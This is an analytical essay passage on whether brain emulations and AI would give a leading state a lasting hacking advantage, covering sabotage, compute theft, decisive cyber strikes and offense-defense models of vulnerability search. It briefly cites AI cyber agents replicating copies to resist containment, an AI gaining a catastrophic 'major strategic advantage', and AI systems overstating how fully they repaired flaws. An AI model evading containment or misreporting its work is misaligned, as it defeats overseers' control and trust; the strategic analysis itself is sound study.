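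Suppose the leading state is five years ahead. If it sabotages the rival's program and sets the rival back a year, the lead grows to six years. If instead the rival steals everything it needs and takes a year to get its first emulation running, the lead shrinks to one year. The leader would need four such acts of sabotage to make up for one such theft. If the two states were equally good at breaking into each other's laboratories, hacking would on balance favour the laggard.

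The two states would not be equally good at hacking, since the leading state has the emulated hackers. A complete theft is also harder than the example assumes. To run one stolen person in real time, the laggard would have to buy about 21,000 chips or take over somebody else's, and it would need engineers who understood the software. The stolen person might also refuse to work for a state that had in effect kidnapped them, though the thief could keep restarting the same saved file and telling it a different story until one worked.

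The laggard might do nearly as well by stealing only the software and the main research results, then scanning its own volunteer. This would avoid both the size problem and the loyalty problem. Preparing and scanning a brain would still take as long as the chemistry requires, so the theft might cut the lead from five years to three rather than to one. Even that would cancel out two years' worth of successful sabotage.

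Theft also has the advantage of being harder to notice than sabotage, because the victim keeps the original. SecurityWeek notes, in an article on RAND's framework, that advanced attackers can copy a model's weights and leave without altering the file, so the owner may never know. Sabotage has to do damage to be useful, and the victim can investigate that damage.

If a leading state deleted its rival's files, the laboratory would notice the same day and restore them from backups. Corrupting the work unnoticed is more promising, and emulation research may be unusually vulnerable to it. Nobody knows beforehand how accurately a model must reproduce each connection, so if an emulation produces only noise, the researchers will probably blame the biology or their own theory. They might spend a year improving a method that worked from the start. Corruption discovered after eight months would set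 them back by up to eight months, plus the time needed to work out which of their other results they can still trust.

The laboratory has some protection, though. It can rebuild a model from the raw scans and compare it with the existing one, or image the same slice of tissue with a second microscope that has never been on the network. These checks are ordinary scientific practice and would also catch many accidental errors, so a good laboratory would do some of them even if it suspected nobody.

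Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state bidding for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from quiet interference with model training to attacks on the power supply and missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Wildeford doubts this in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), partly because states may not see enough of one another's projects to know when to act, and partly because sabotage is less dependable than a nuclear strike.

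In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account, the state with the strongest motive for sabotage is the one that fears falling behind. This is a problem for the hacking argument, in which the leader is the saboteur. A rival that knew the leading state was close to a working emulation would have good reason to strike first, before the leader had emulated hackers to protect it.

Wildeford's objection about visibility seems weaker for emulation than for AI, at least early on. A program that has to slice and scan whole brains needs specialised microscopes and staff who can handle tissue, and a foreign intelligence service could notice the equipment orders. The objection about reliability becomes stronger once the first emulation works, because the leading state can store copies at a dozen sites, some offline, and a rival would have to destroy them all. From then on, a rival's best hope would be to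 steal the results, and the leading state would have to use many of its emulated hackers for defence.

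## Turning access into lasting advantage

Hackers can do damage quickly, but their victims can often undo it quickly too. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 230,000 people, but they had electricity again within six hours because the hackers had mostly switched off equipment that still worked. When a sniper attack in 2013 broke equipment at an electrical substation in California, repairs took 27 days, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015).

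Maschmeyer's general explanation for the difference is that hackers depend on staying hidden, while an army can go on fighting after the enemy has seen it. Hackers work through the victim's own computers, so once the victim finds them, it can delete their software and patch the flaw they used.

A leading state therefore gains a lasting advantage only if the rival can't undo the effect, or if the state uses the time before the rival recovers to gain something else.

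| Use of access | What it yields | How soon | What the rival can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Plans, designs, research results | As soon as somebody has read the files | Change its passwords and plans, but not take the knowledge back |
| Disruption | A period in which a system doesn't work | Minutes after the order, following months of preparation | Restart machines and restore backups |
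| Coercion | A concession | When the rival gives in, if it does | Refuse, or find and close the access behind the threat |
| Seizing computers | Computing power for the thief, and less for the owner | Hours, once the thief's software is in place | Wipe the machines or switch them off |

Espionage gives the longest-lasting advantage. In the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, Chinese intelligence spent months copying the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors, as Just Security recounts. Those files stay useful for decades because they describe people's relatives and pasts, which the government can't change the way it can change passwords. But a state that already has emulations has less to learn from its rivals than they have to learn from it, which weakens the case that hacking would turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

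Disruption usually ends when the victim restores its systems. Corrupted data may do harm for longer, because the victim has to notice the corruption first. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a simulated conflict in which an AI agent playing China began by disrupting the contractors that move American military supplies. The American side was busy defending many systems at once, so the agent then turned to undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, and tried to corrupt its data. The simulation shows what an AI attacker would choose, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work on a real army's supplies.

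To coerce a rival by threatening its power grid, a state has to show that it can switch the grid off, but the rival's engineers then learn where to look for the intrusion. Exposure is a serious setback if the attack took nineteen months from start to finish, as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid did. Emulated hackers would make it less of a setback, because a state that had entered twenty systems could reveal one of them and truthfully say that it had others.

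The rival might still refuse to make concessions. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that players in wargames, including national security experts, are unlikely to escalate in response to cyberattacks alone. One likely reason is that the attacks are covert, so politicians can hide the damage for a while and avoid public pressure to respond. This reluctance to escalate makes it safer for a leading state to attack, but it also suggests that cyberattacks don't frighten their victims enough to win concessions.

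### If computing power is easy to steal

Seizing computers is different, because an emulation needs a computer to exist. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that much depends on whether owners can keep control of their processors. Emulation seems comparatively safe if property rights in computing time are essentially enforceable, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

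This is plausible because, as long as owners keep control of their computers, a state can add emulated hackers only as fast as it can buy or build more computers, which its rivals can observe and try to match. If computing power is easy to steal, a small group with one stolen emulation might soon have more hackers than a government does.

Eckersley and Sandberg also drew three conclusions about how research should proceed:

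- Emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because processors will be slower and the effects more gradual.
- It may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They considered this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.
- If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, open development makes emulation safer. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make it more dangerous.

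They saw some reasons to think security is achievable, and so tentatively favoured open scientific methods and open-source software. Openness would also weaken the hacking argument, since a state can hardly be the only one with emulations if everyone can download the software. But if computers are insecure, anyone who can take over enough of them can run that software too.

Eckersley was less comfortable with existing hardware in the August 2015 conversation. Many devices leak information through their power use or timing, and they contain small sub-computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously redesigned to withstand modern attacks. Eckersley thought that engineers would have to rebuild hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. The case for openness therefore depends on a condition that computers did not meet in 2015. AI models easily took over the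 hardened network Zero Energy, which suggests that computers still don't meet it.

### How stolen computers could multiply

Theft of computing power could feed on itself, because stolen computers can run more emulated hackers, who can steal more computers. Suppose each emulated hacker seizes enough computing power in a day to run *c* more, while owners recover a fraction *l* of the stolen computers each day. If the thief starts with *n*₀ emulated hackers on stolen machines, then after *t* days there are

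*n*₀ e^((*c* − *l*)*t*).

The number of emulated hackers grows if the capture rate *c* exceeds the loss rate *l*, and shrinks if *c* is below *l*. With a capture rate of 0.10 per day and a loss rate of 0.04, the number doubles about every twelve days, so ten emulated hackers become about 370 in two months. If owners raise the loss rate to 0.12 by recovering their machines faster, the ten fall to about three over the same period. A modest change in how quickly owners recover their machines can therefore determine whether the number grows or shrinks.

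Running the hackers faster does not increase how much they steal per chip, because an emulation running at 10 times human speed does ten times as much thinking but needs about ten times as many chips.

The number of chips each emulation needs is a much bigger problem. If one emulated hacker needs 21,000 high-end chips, as a rough estimate suggests, a capture rate of 0.10 requires each hacker to seize 2,100 of them a day. An AI hacker that needs 16 chips would have to seize fewer than two a day. On hardware like today's, AI systems would make this loop dangerous long before emulations would.

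Criminals already steal computing power on a large scale. Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulating a million machines to investigate botnets* (2010) describes networks of hijacked computers, called botnets, that send spam and steal data. Some have included millions of machines. A million home computers with eight gigabytes of memory each could hold four emulated people. But if the simulation had to exchange signals between machines for every millisecond of brain time, and each message took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the emulations would run at a fiftieth of human speed at best. A thief who wanted useful hackers would therefore need chips close together in data centres.

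Data centre owners have strong reasons to notice if their chips are hijacked. At $2 per chip per hour, losing 21,000 chips costs an owner about $1 million a day, and paying customers will complain that their work has stopped.

Owners who can't find the thief can still make the machines less useful. *Computing Under Occupation* assumes that a hostile force controls the world's PCs, and looks for ways to destroy their economic value to that force without badly harming the owners. An emulation would be vulnerable to these methods because it needs so many machines at once. If each machine holds eight chips and restarts at a random moment once a month, an emulation spread over 2,700 machines would lose one about every 16 minutes, while an AI hacker on two machines would lose one about every two weeks. The emulation would need spare machines and would have to save its state constantly.

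Using the same software everywhere affects both rates. Eckersley pointed out that a well-funded monoculture can be very hard to break into, but a single break-in compromises every system. Shared software therefore helps the thief at first but later helps the owners, because a single patch can shut the thief out of all the machines at once.

The loss rate falls if the intruder can hide copies in many places. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI cyber weapons could resist containment in ways that no physical system can, because they can replicate and embed redundant copies of themselves across networks. They propose AI defences, controls on the spread of such weapons, and non-digital fallbacks. Their worry applies less to emulations, because sending a single 1,700-terabyte emulation over a fast line takes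 16 days.

The loop also ends when there are no chips left to steal. If the world had 20 million suitable chips, together they would run about 940 emulated hackers or 1.25 million AI hackers. A leading state might do better to buy chips quietly than to fight their owners for them, although theft also deprives a rival of chips.

All of this could change if computers are far more powerful by the time emulation works. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once computers, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough. Computers were the last to be ready in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If computers come last, a million dollars of hardware runs somewhere between a thousandth of an emulation and one whole emulation. (The 21,000 chips would cost about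 $530 million at $25,000 each, which is near the bottom of that range.)

If neuroscience or scanning is the last technology needed for brain emulation to arrive, computers may have improved for decades in the meantime. In a quarter of those scenarios, a million dollars runs several billion emulations. A stolen $1,000 laptop could then run several million hackers, and almost no loss rate would be high enough to stop them. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extreme cases, which occur when the brain proves unexpectedly simple, and warned that the model mostly combines one person's guesses. But even in a much milder case, emulations would no longer be too big to run on stolen machines.

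These scenarios support Eckersley and Sandberg's view that sooner is safer, but they count against scanning brains before understanding them. Neuroscience would then be the last requirement met, and Sandberg notes that a breakthrough in it could come suddenly, after society had stopped paying attention. The world might start with a wider variety of emulations, but it would also have less warning and far more computers worth stealing.

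### The case for a decisive strike

The strongest claim for hacking is that one attack could remove the rival's ability to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), a testimony to senators, gives a "splendid first cyber strike" as an example of a wonder weapon. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent, at the touch of a button. A state that could copy its best hackers cheaply would have a similar workforce.

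To prevent a cyber reply, though, the attacker has to find everything the rival could use to make one. Suppose the rival has 200 separate teams, each with its own tools and a way into some of the leading state's systems, and the strike has a 99 percent chance of disabling each team. On average two teams survive, and the chance that none does is about 13 percent. Some teams may also keep their exploits on computers that have never been online, and a few such laptops in a safe could give the rival most of the protection it needs.

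However, the strike can give a lasting advantage even if it disrupts the rival only briefly. Shulman considered an economy of emulations that doubles in size every few weeks. If two such economies both double every three weeks, and a strike makes one of them start nine weeks late, it will be an eighth of the other's size for as long as they keep growing at the same rate. This is the best argument that brief effects can be decisive, and it is strongest when the rival is only weeks from its own first emulation. If the rival is years behind, the leading state will outgrow it anyway and has little need for the strike.

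An advantage short of total victory may also be enough. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI could have this without being able to take over the world. It might act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people, or it might only want to act more freely and fend off takeover attempts by stronger AIs. Sotala also argues that an AI could pose such a risk with a few crucial capabilities, well before it surpasses people at everything.

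If hacking is such a capability, a state with emulated hackers could become extremely dangerous while its economy and army remained ordinary. But Sotala's standard measures the harm an actor could do, and to gain an advantage a state must benefit from that harm. Wrecking a rival's hospitals and banks would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't make the attacker safer, particularly if the rival still had working nuclear missiles.

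A rival's nuclear missiles limit what the leading state can demand. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy said that nuclear deterrence, which depends mainly on the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, does not end coercion, intense competition or even the risk of war. A rival would probably not start a nuclear war over falling a year behind in brain research. The leading state could therefore gain more from quietly delaying that research than from a dramatic strike, because it could do so repeatedly without ever giving the rival a good enough reason to use its missiles.

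Mitre's testimony also contains an argument against the decisive strike. It cites historical research finding that adopting a new technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. The leading state would need armed forces and agencies that could act on what its hackers made possible, and Mitre does not assume that the inventor will be best at this.

Even a strike that would fail is dangerous if somebody expects it to succeed. Mitre warns that beliefs about a first-mover advantage could become as critical as the technology itself. In the earlier Open Philanthropy conversation, Eckersley thought that groups of emulations that feared one another might have an incentive to attack first, and that the attacks might escalate unexpectedly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War to suggest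 making a country's AI industry resilient enough that an attacker gains little by striking first. For an emulation program, this would mean keeping spare hardware and offline copies at several sites.

### What hacking has achieved in conflict

Maschmeyer chose Russia's campaign against Ukraine after 2013 as a test because it should have been an easy case for hackers. Sandworm, one of the most skilled hacking groups in the world, carried out four of the five major operations and had years to improve. Many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology, and Russia had spies inside Ukrainian institutions. Even so, Maschmeyer judges that the attack on the election and both attacks on the power grid had negligible strategic value.

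Russia made its main gains in those years by other means. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, withdrew from negotiations with the European Union after a secret meeting with Vladimir Putin. When Yanukovych's government fell, Russia used local proxies and soldiers without insignia to take Crimea. Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed to this or to the fighting in the Donbas region. Cyberattacks played only a modest part in the full-scale invasion of 2022.

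This record shows that skilled hackers with good access can black out a city without changing the course of a conflict. But these were human hackers short of time and staff, so we can't infer from it what a thousand times more labour would do.

Maschmeyer explains this by the "subversive trilemma", a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Working quickly leads to mistakes, a wider reach makes discovery more likely, and firmer control requires longer testing or fewer targets. An operation can maximize at most two of the three, and Maschmeyer thinks one with strategic value requires hackers with both exceptional skill and exceptional luck.

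Control can fail even when nobody intends harm. The Morris worm, released in 1988, was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so fast and used so much capacity that it caused massive disruption. Stuxnet took five years to make, yet a Belarusian antivirus firm still found it after it had spread far beyond its target.

In some respects, hackers have fewer options than spies. A spy who can't pick a lock can force the door or blackmail the person who has the key, but nobody can force a computer to accept an exploit that doesn't work. According to Ewbank's (2025) review, Maschmeyer's later book *Subversion* concludes that cyber operations face even tighter constraints than traditional ones.

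### Which limits would emulated hackers relax?

The trilemma describes trade-offs for a given amount of skill and labour, so a state with far more of both could improve on all three at once. Sulmeyer expects AI to expand the strategic potential of cyber operations significantly, mainly by making the shortage of experts less severe.

Speed would improve most, at least in the parts of an operation that consist of thinking. In a reply to Healey, Maschmeyer argued that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. This would be a problem for a leading state in a hurry, but emulated hackers could work on an urgent operation without rushing. At a speedup of 100, they would experience more than eight years in a month of ordinary time.

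The government itself may be slower to change. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command is slow because its organisation inherited a culture of patience from the National Security Agency, not because it lacks skill or technology. The article recommends delegating authority to the people who can use it. If an operation needs ten approvals, one after another, from living officials who take two days each, it will take at least twenty days however fast the hackers think. The state could let emulated officers approve operations, but it would then be trusting them not to start a war.

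Emulated hackers would improve secrecy less than speed, and a large strike depends heavily on secrecy. Suppose the strike requires hidden access to 500 networks, and each intrusion has a 2 percent chance of being discovered before the chosen day. The rival would discover about ten intrusions on average, and almost certainly at least one. If faster preparation cut the risk to 0.2 percent each, the rival would discover one on average, and the chance of complete surprise would rise to 37 percent.

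Extra labour can also limit how much a defender learns from finding one intrusion. Human teams often reuse tools because writing new ones takes time, so a defender who finds one intrusion can search for the same tool elsewhere. A large emulated workforce could write different software for each of the 500 networks. A rival that found one intrusion would still know that somebody had broken in, but it couldn't find the others by searching for the same software.

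Control would improve where the state can rehearse on exact copies of its target, but much less where an attack depends on unfamiliar machinery or on how people react. Some states may accept less control. According to CNAS, the unreliability of AI systems favours attackers who tolerate collateral damage, because failures harm them less than they harm defenders. A leading state that didn't care whose computers it broke could attack faster and more intensely, but it would also hit neutral countries and perhaps its own companies, much as NotPetya hit unintended victims.

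Larger numbers could also make brief effects last longer. If each attack on a power grid causes a six-hour blackout, a state with a hundred separate attacks ready could in principle keep the power off for 25 days, nearly as long as the repairs took in California. But the victim would learn from each attack. After the third or fourth, its engineers might disconnect the control computers and operate the switches by hand, and the remaining attacks would have no computers to target.

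## When defenders search the same software

The people who maintain a program can search it for flaws, just as hackers can. A flaw is useless to the hackers once the maintainers repair it, so an attacking state gains only from flaws that it finds and the defenders miss.

### Two sides searching

Suppose again that a program has *N* flaws and that each takes an average of *M* hours to find. If attackers search for *A* hours, their chance of finding any particular flaw is 1 − e^(−*A*/*M*). If defenders search for *D* hours, their chance of having missed it is e^(−*D*/*M*). Suppose also that the two sides search independently and that defenders repair everything they find at once, though in practice repairs take time to reach every machine. On average, the attackers then hold

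*N*(1 − e^(−*A*/*M*))e^(−*D*/*M*)

flaws that the defenders don't know about. For a program with 1,000 flaws and an *M* of 100,000 hours, this gives the following numbers.

| Hours the attackers search | Flaws they hold if defenders search just as long | Flaws they hold if defenders stop at 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 148 | 148 |
| 70,000 | 250 | 412 |
| 200,000 | 117 | 708 |
| 500,000 | 7 | 813 |
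| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 819 |

If both sides find a share *p* of the *N* flaws, the attackers hold *Np*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defenders have missed. If both sides grow equally, this number rises to *N*/4 when *p* is one half, then falls towards zero. If only the attackers grow, it keeps rising towards 819, the total the defenders have missed.

The last column shows the case the hacking argument assumes, in which the leading state multiplies its workforce and the rival can't. But defenders don't have to match the attackers, because under the formula the leading state can't hold more than *N*e^(−*D*/*M*) flaws, however many emulated hackers it runs. If defenders search for 691,000 hours, a year's work for about 345 people, they leave an average of one flaw for even an unlimited workforce to find.

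An attacker may need only one flaw, though. When both sides search for 500,000 hours, the attackers hold seven on average and almost certainly have at least one, but when both search for a million hours, the chance that they have any is about 4 percent. Equal growth in searching therefore barely changes the attackers' chance of having a flaw for a long time, then suddenly lowers it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* expresses doubt that a single offense-defense balance is worth defining, partly because the term can refer to the difficulty of attack, the extent of the damage or the scope for coercion.

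### Why effort helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found the same pattern with a simpler model in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They measured effort in expected finds and assumed that finds rise in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. If there are *N* flaws, and the attackers' effort *A* and the defenders' effort *D* are each no more than *N*, the attackers hold *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defenders haven't found. When both sides make equal effort, this number also peaks at *N*/4, and it falls to zero when each side has found every flaw.

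Garfinkel and Dafoe compare software to a border that a country is trying to wall off. A half-built wall is of little use because attackers go through the gap, so finishing it far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself better if both sides had spent twice as much.

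Some contests never come to favour the defender. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, then on average one of ten missiles gets past ten interceptors, and 100 of 1,000 get past a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path. Deceptive emails may be more like missiles than software flaws, because each new message is another chance to fool somebody, whereas a repaired flaw normally stays repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe left the case of deceptive emails for later work.

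In their software model, they assume that the flaws the two sides find are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort. They conclude that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't alter the basic pattern, but the changes can matter a lot to a state estimating how long its advantage will last.

Suppose programmers add 200 flaws a year in new code, and defenders take an average of six months to find each one. At any time, there are about 100 flaws that defenders haven't found, and attackers who search equally fast have found about 50 of them. If both sides search ten times faster, that 50 falls to five. But if AI also lets programmers write ten times as much code of the same quality, it rises back to 50. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably bring more products to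 defend, and more complex ones, although it may also help people design less vulnerable systems.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved a related result about attacks on AI systems. Repeated testing and repair eventually stop every attack if the list of possible attacks is fixed and finite, each attack keeps some minimum chance of being discovered, and repairs stay in place. If the list keeps growing, defenders still eventually stop each particular attack, but there may always be another that works. The same would apply to a program whose owners keep adding features.

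Differences in difficulty can also delay the turn towards defence. If flaws again come in groups of 20, each group ten times harder to find than the last, the attackers hold roughly

20 × log₁₀(1 + *A*/*D*)

flaws for as long as harder groups remain. With equal effort, this is about six, whether each side searches for a thousand hours or a million. With a thousand times the defenders' effort, it is about 60. In this case only the ratio matters, so a leading state would keep its advantage until the searchers reached the hardest flaws. This is the version of the model most favourable to the hacking argument.

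### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A bug collision occurs when two parties independently discover the same vulnerability. If collisions are rare, an attacker can keep a stock of flaws for years. Garfinkel and Dafoe recount Eric Rescorla's argument that defenders' searches do little to reduce attackers' stocks, because a flaw that a defender finds is unlikely to be one an attacker has also found.

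The best-known evidence that two parties rarely find the same flaw is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private group's zero-day exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public, and a flaw had a 5.7 percent chance of being discovered independently within a year. CyberScoop reports chances of 0.87 percent within 90 days and 40 percent within 14 years.

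Under the two-sided model, a 5.7 percent chance of discovery suggests that the rest of the world searched for only about 0.06*M* hours a year. At that pace, reaching the attackers' peak at 0.69*M* hours would take twelve years. Software was therefore probably still in the early stage, where more effort on both sides helps attackers. The estimate is rough because the collection was small and may have contained unusually obscure flaws.

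In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more collisions in a set of over 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for Android. For those two products, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. These figures don't contradict RAND's, because RAND measured how often a private group's secret vulnerabilities became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often different people found the same flaw in widely watched software. Neither study could compare the secret collections of two rival states.

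AI seems to have made collisions much more common. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source developers, that maintainers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were receiving duplicate reports from different groups within a few days. In May, Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the same discussion that the project was receiving more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

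If all of Samba's flaws were equally easy to find, and reports landed on them at random, a one-third share of repeats would mean that searchers had already found about 53 percent of the flaws. That would put Samba almost exactly at the attackers' peak. The figure is unreliable because some flaws are much easier to find than others, so repeats pile up on the easy ones and make the search look more complete than it is. People also stop reporting a flaw once the maintainers have fixed it, which hides some repeats and makes the search look less complete.

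Defenders benefit when they often find the same flaws as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 60. If the finds are independent, the defenders miss 24 of the attackers' 60. If both sides use the same AI model and 90 percent of their finds overlap, the defenders miss six. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might make finds more correlated.

This also gives a leading state a reason to want emulations. If everyone searches with similar AI models, the flaws worth keeping are those the models tend to miss. An unusual human mind may be good at finding them, though extra copies of that mind would again add little.

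### Are the flaws running out?

Evidence from before AI is mixed on whether software runs out of flaws. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* found signs that OpenBSD was running out, but a later analysis of more data found that the decline started later and was slower. Repair rates should fall as flaws get scarce, but *Software Security Economics* found no evidence of this in three software systems.

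Firefox has since become the most closely watched case. Mozilla, which develops the browser, searched it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. A later search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in version 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

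Defenders can't stop after one large search. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks the defects are "finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. But in November OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had identified another 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Either the April search with Mythos missed many flaws, or programmers have introduced new ones since.

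We can't settle the question by counting published flaws, because companies don't have to assign public identifiers to flaws they find themselves. Mozilla also used to group its internal memory bugs under a single identifier and now publishes a separate advisory for each, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, so a rise in the count may partly reflect a change in reporting.

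Still, the Firefox case shows that a well-organised defender can use cheap AI labour on the same scale as an attacker. A state that had stored a dozen Firefox flaws in January could easily have lost some of them to fixes by May without using any.

### Can AI repair what it finds?

Defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them, so DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked competing AI systems to do both. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier, Adkins and Evron expect this to become routine. They imagine developers repairing flaws automatically before releasing a program. Later, organisations might repair software they bought without waiting for the vendor. They call this speculation, and note that a customer's own repair might be wrong, clash with other software or raise questions of legal liability.

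In the best comparison of AI attack and AI repair, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave AI systems paired tasks, one to exploit a flaw and one to repair it. The five main test environments used flaws without public solutions, so the models couldn't look up the answers. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In the most one-sided, attack averaged 0.60 out of 1 and repair 0.08. A repair also has to leave the program working to score well, so the gap doesn't directly measure an attacker's advantage.

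They also tested three AI systems on 209 flaws that were already public.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 repaired three more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex, so a defender would do slightly better with GPT-5.5, even though attackers would gain more from it. GPT-5.3-Codex looks like the best model for defence only because it is less capable at attack.

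Many repairs that pass a first test are incomplete. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit no longer succeeded, and in 92 of them another exploit did. Some of these points came in the middle of unfinished work, so the share of final repairs that fail may be smaller. In a separate experiment, an attacker that could read the defender's changes and try again won 115 of 117 rounds, though this includes rounds in which the repair broke the program. AI systems also overrated their own work. In twelve cases with known scores, a system reported that it had completely repaired a nonpublic flaw, and nine of those repairs fell short of full marks.

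Bad repairs would change the two-sided model considerably. If one repair in ten leaves its flaw usable, attackers with unlimited labour can still use 100 of 1,000 flaws after the defenders have found every one. Searching for new flaws doesn't help with these, so the defenders have to test their own repairs by attacking them, which is a sensible use for any spare AI labour.

### Removing whole kinds of flaw

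Defenders can also try to make some flaws impossible instead of finding each one. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes beyond the end of the space it set aside for some data, or uses that space after giving it up. Older languages such as C allow these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent them, partly by rejecting dangerous code before the program runs and partly by checking each access while it runs.

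For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that makes the program write outside the memory it should use. In a memory-safe language, a check would normally stop that write. The program might still crash, but the attacker couldn't use the write to take it over.

Memory errors are a large group of software flaws. Of the 209 public flaws that Heldt and colleagues tested, 113 were reads outside the proper memory, 30 were writes outside it and 20 were uses of memory that the program had already released. They chose the set for its memory flaws, so it doesn't measure how common such flaws are in general, but it shows how many separate repairs a change of programming language could make unnecessary.

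A memory-safe language doesn't prevent business-logic flaws such as the double refund, or stop a server from giving the wrong person access to a file. Programmers switch off some of the checks when they need to control hardware or call older code. Moving an old program to a memory-safe language also means rewriting it, which can introduce new mistakes in its rules.

Mathematical proof can go further than searching. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove that the code does this for every possible input, with a computer checking each step. No number of emulated hackers, however long they searched, could find an input that breaks the proven property. In the two-sided model, proof removes a flaw from *N*, whereas searching only lowers the chance of having missed it.

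But a proof covers only the requirements the engineers wrote down. If they forgot to require that a refund happen only once, a program that allows two can still be proved correct. A proof about code usually assumes that the hardware works as described, so it may not cover a processor that leaks secrets through its timing or power use. A proof also doesn't protect against a stolen password or a bribed administrator.

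Proving code correct has been practical mainly for small programs, such as the operating system kernel seL4, because it takes much more work than writing the code. AI systems or emulations could do this work, and checking a proof takes little effort. A defender could therefore accept a proof from an AI system it doesn't trust, as long as people had read the property being proved and trusted the program that checks the proof. The defender would still have to rebuild its most important systems around small proven parts, as Anderson suggested long before AI could help.

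### Can a rival defend itself without emulations?

For most software, AI would probably be enough. If an hour of AI searching is as good as an expert's hour and costs $32, the rent for 16 chips, then the 691,000 hours needed to bring the expected number of missed flaws down to one would cost about $22 million. Emulated hackers, at roughly $42,000 an hour, would cost about $29 billion for the same search. So a rival with ordinary AI could search more than a leading state that relied on emulations alone.

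The weak point in this argument is that it treats an hour of AI searching as equal to an hour of searching by an emulated expert. If an AI model can't recognise 50 of a program's 1,000 flaws, more AI searching will never find them. An emulated expert who can recognise them would give the leading state up to 50 ways to break in.

According to The Next Web, Mozilla had seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This suggests that AI can find many of the same flaws as an emulated expert, but it doesn't show that AI can find all of them, as the rival needs.

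A rival would also need AI that is willing to attack. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that defenders have to exploit their own systems to predict what attackers will do, because tools that only detect flaws reveal little about how an attack would unfold. They would keep such AI on monitored cyber ranges and use its findings to train defensive systems. They focus on criminals seeking profit and explicitly exclude attackers with a state's capabilities, but a state's target needs this kind of testing at least as much.

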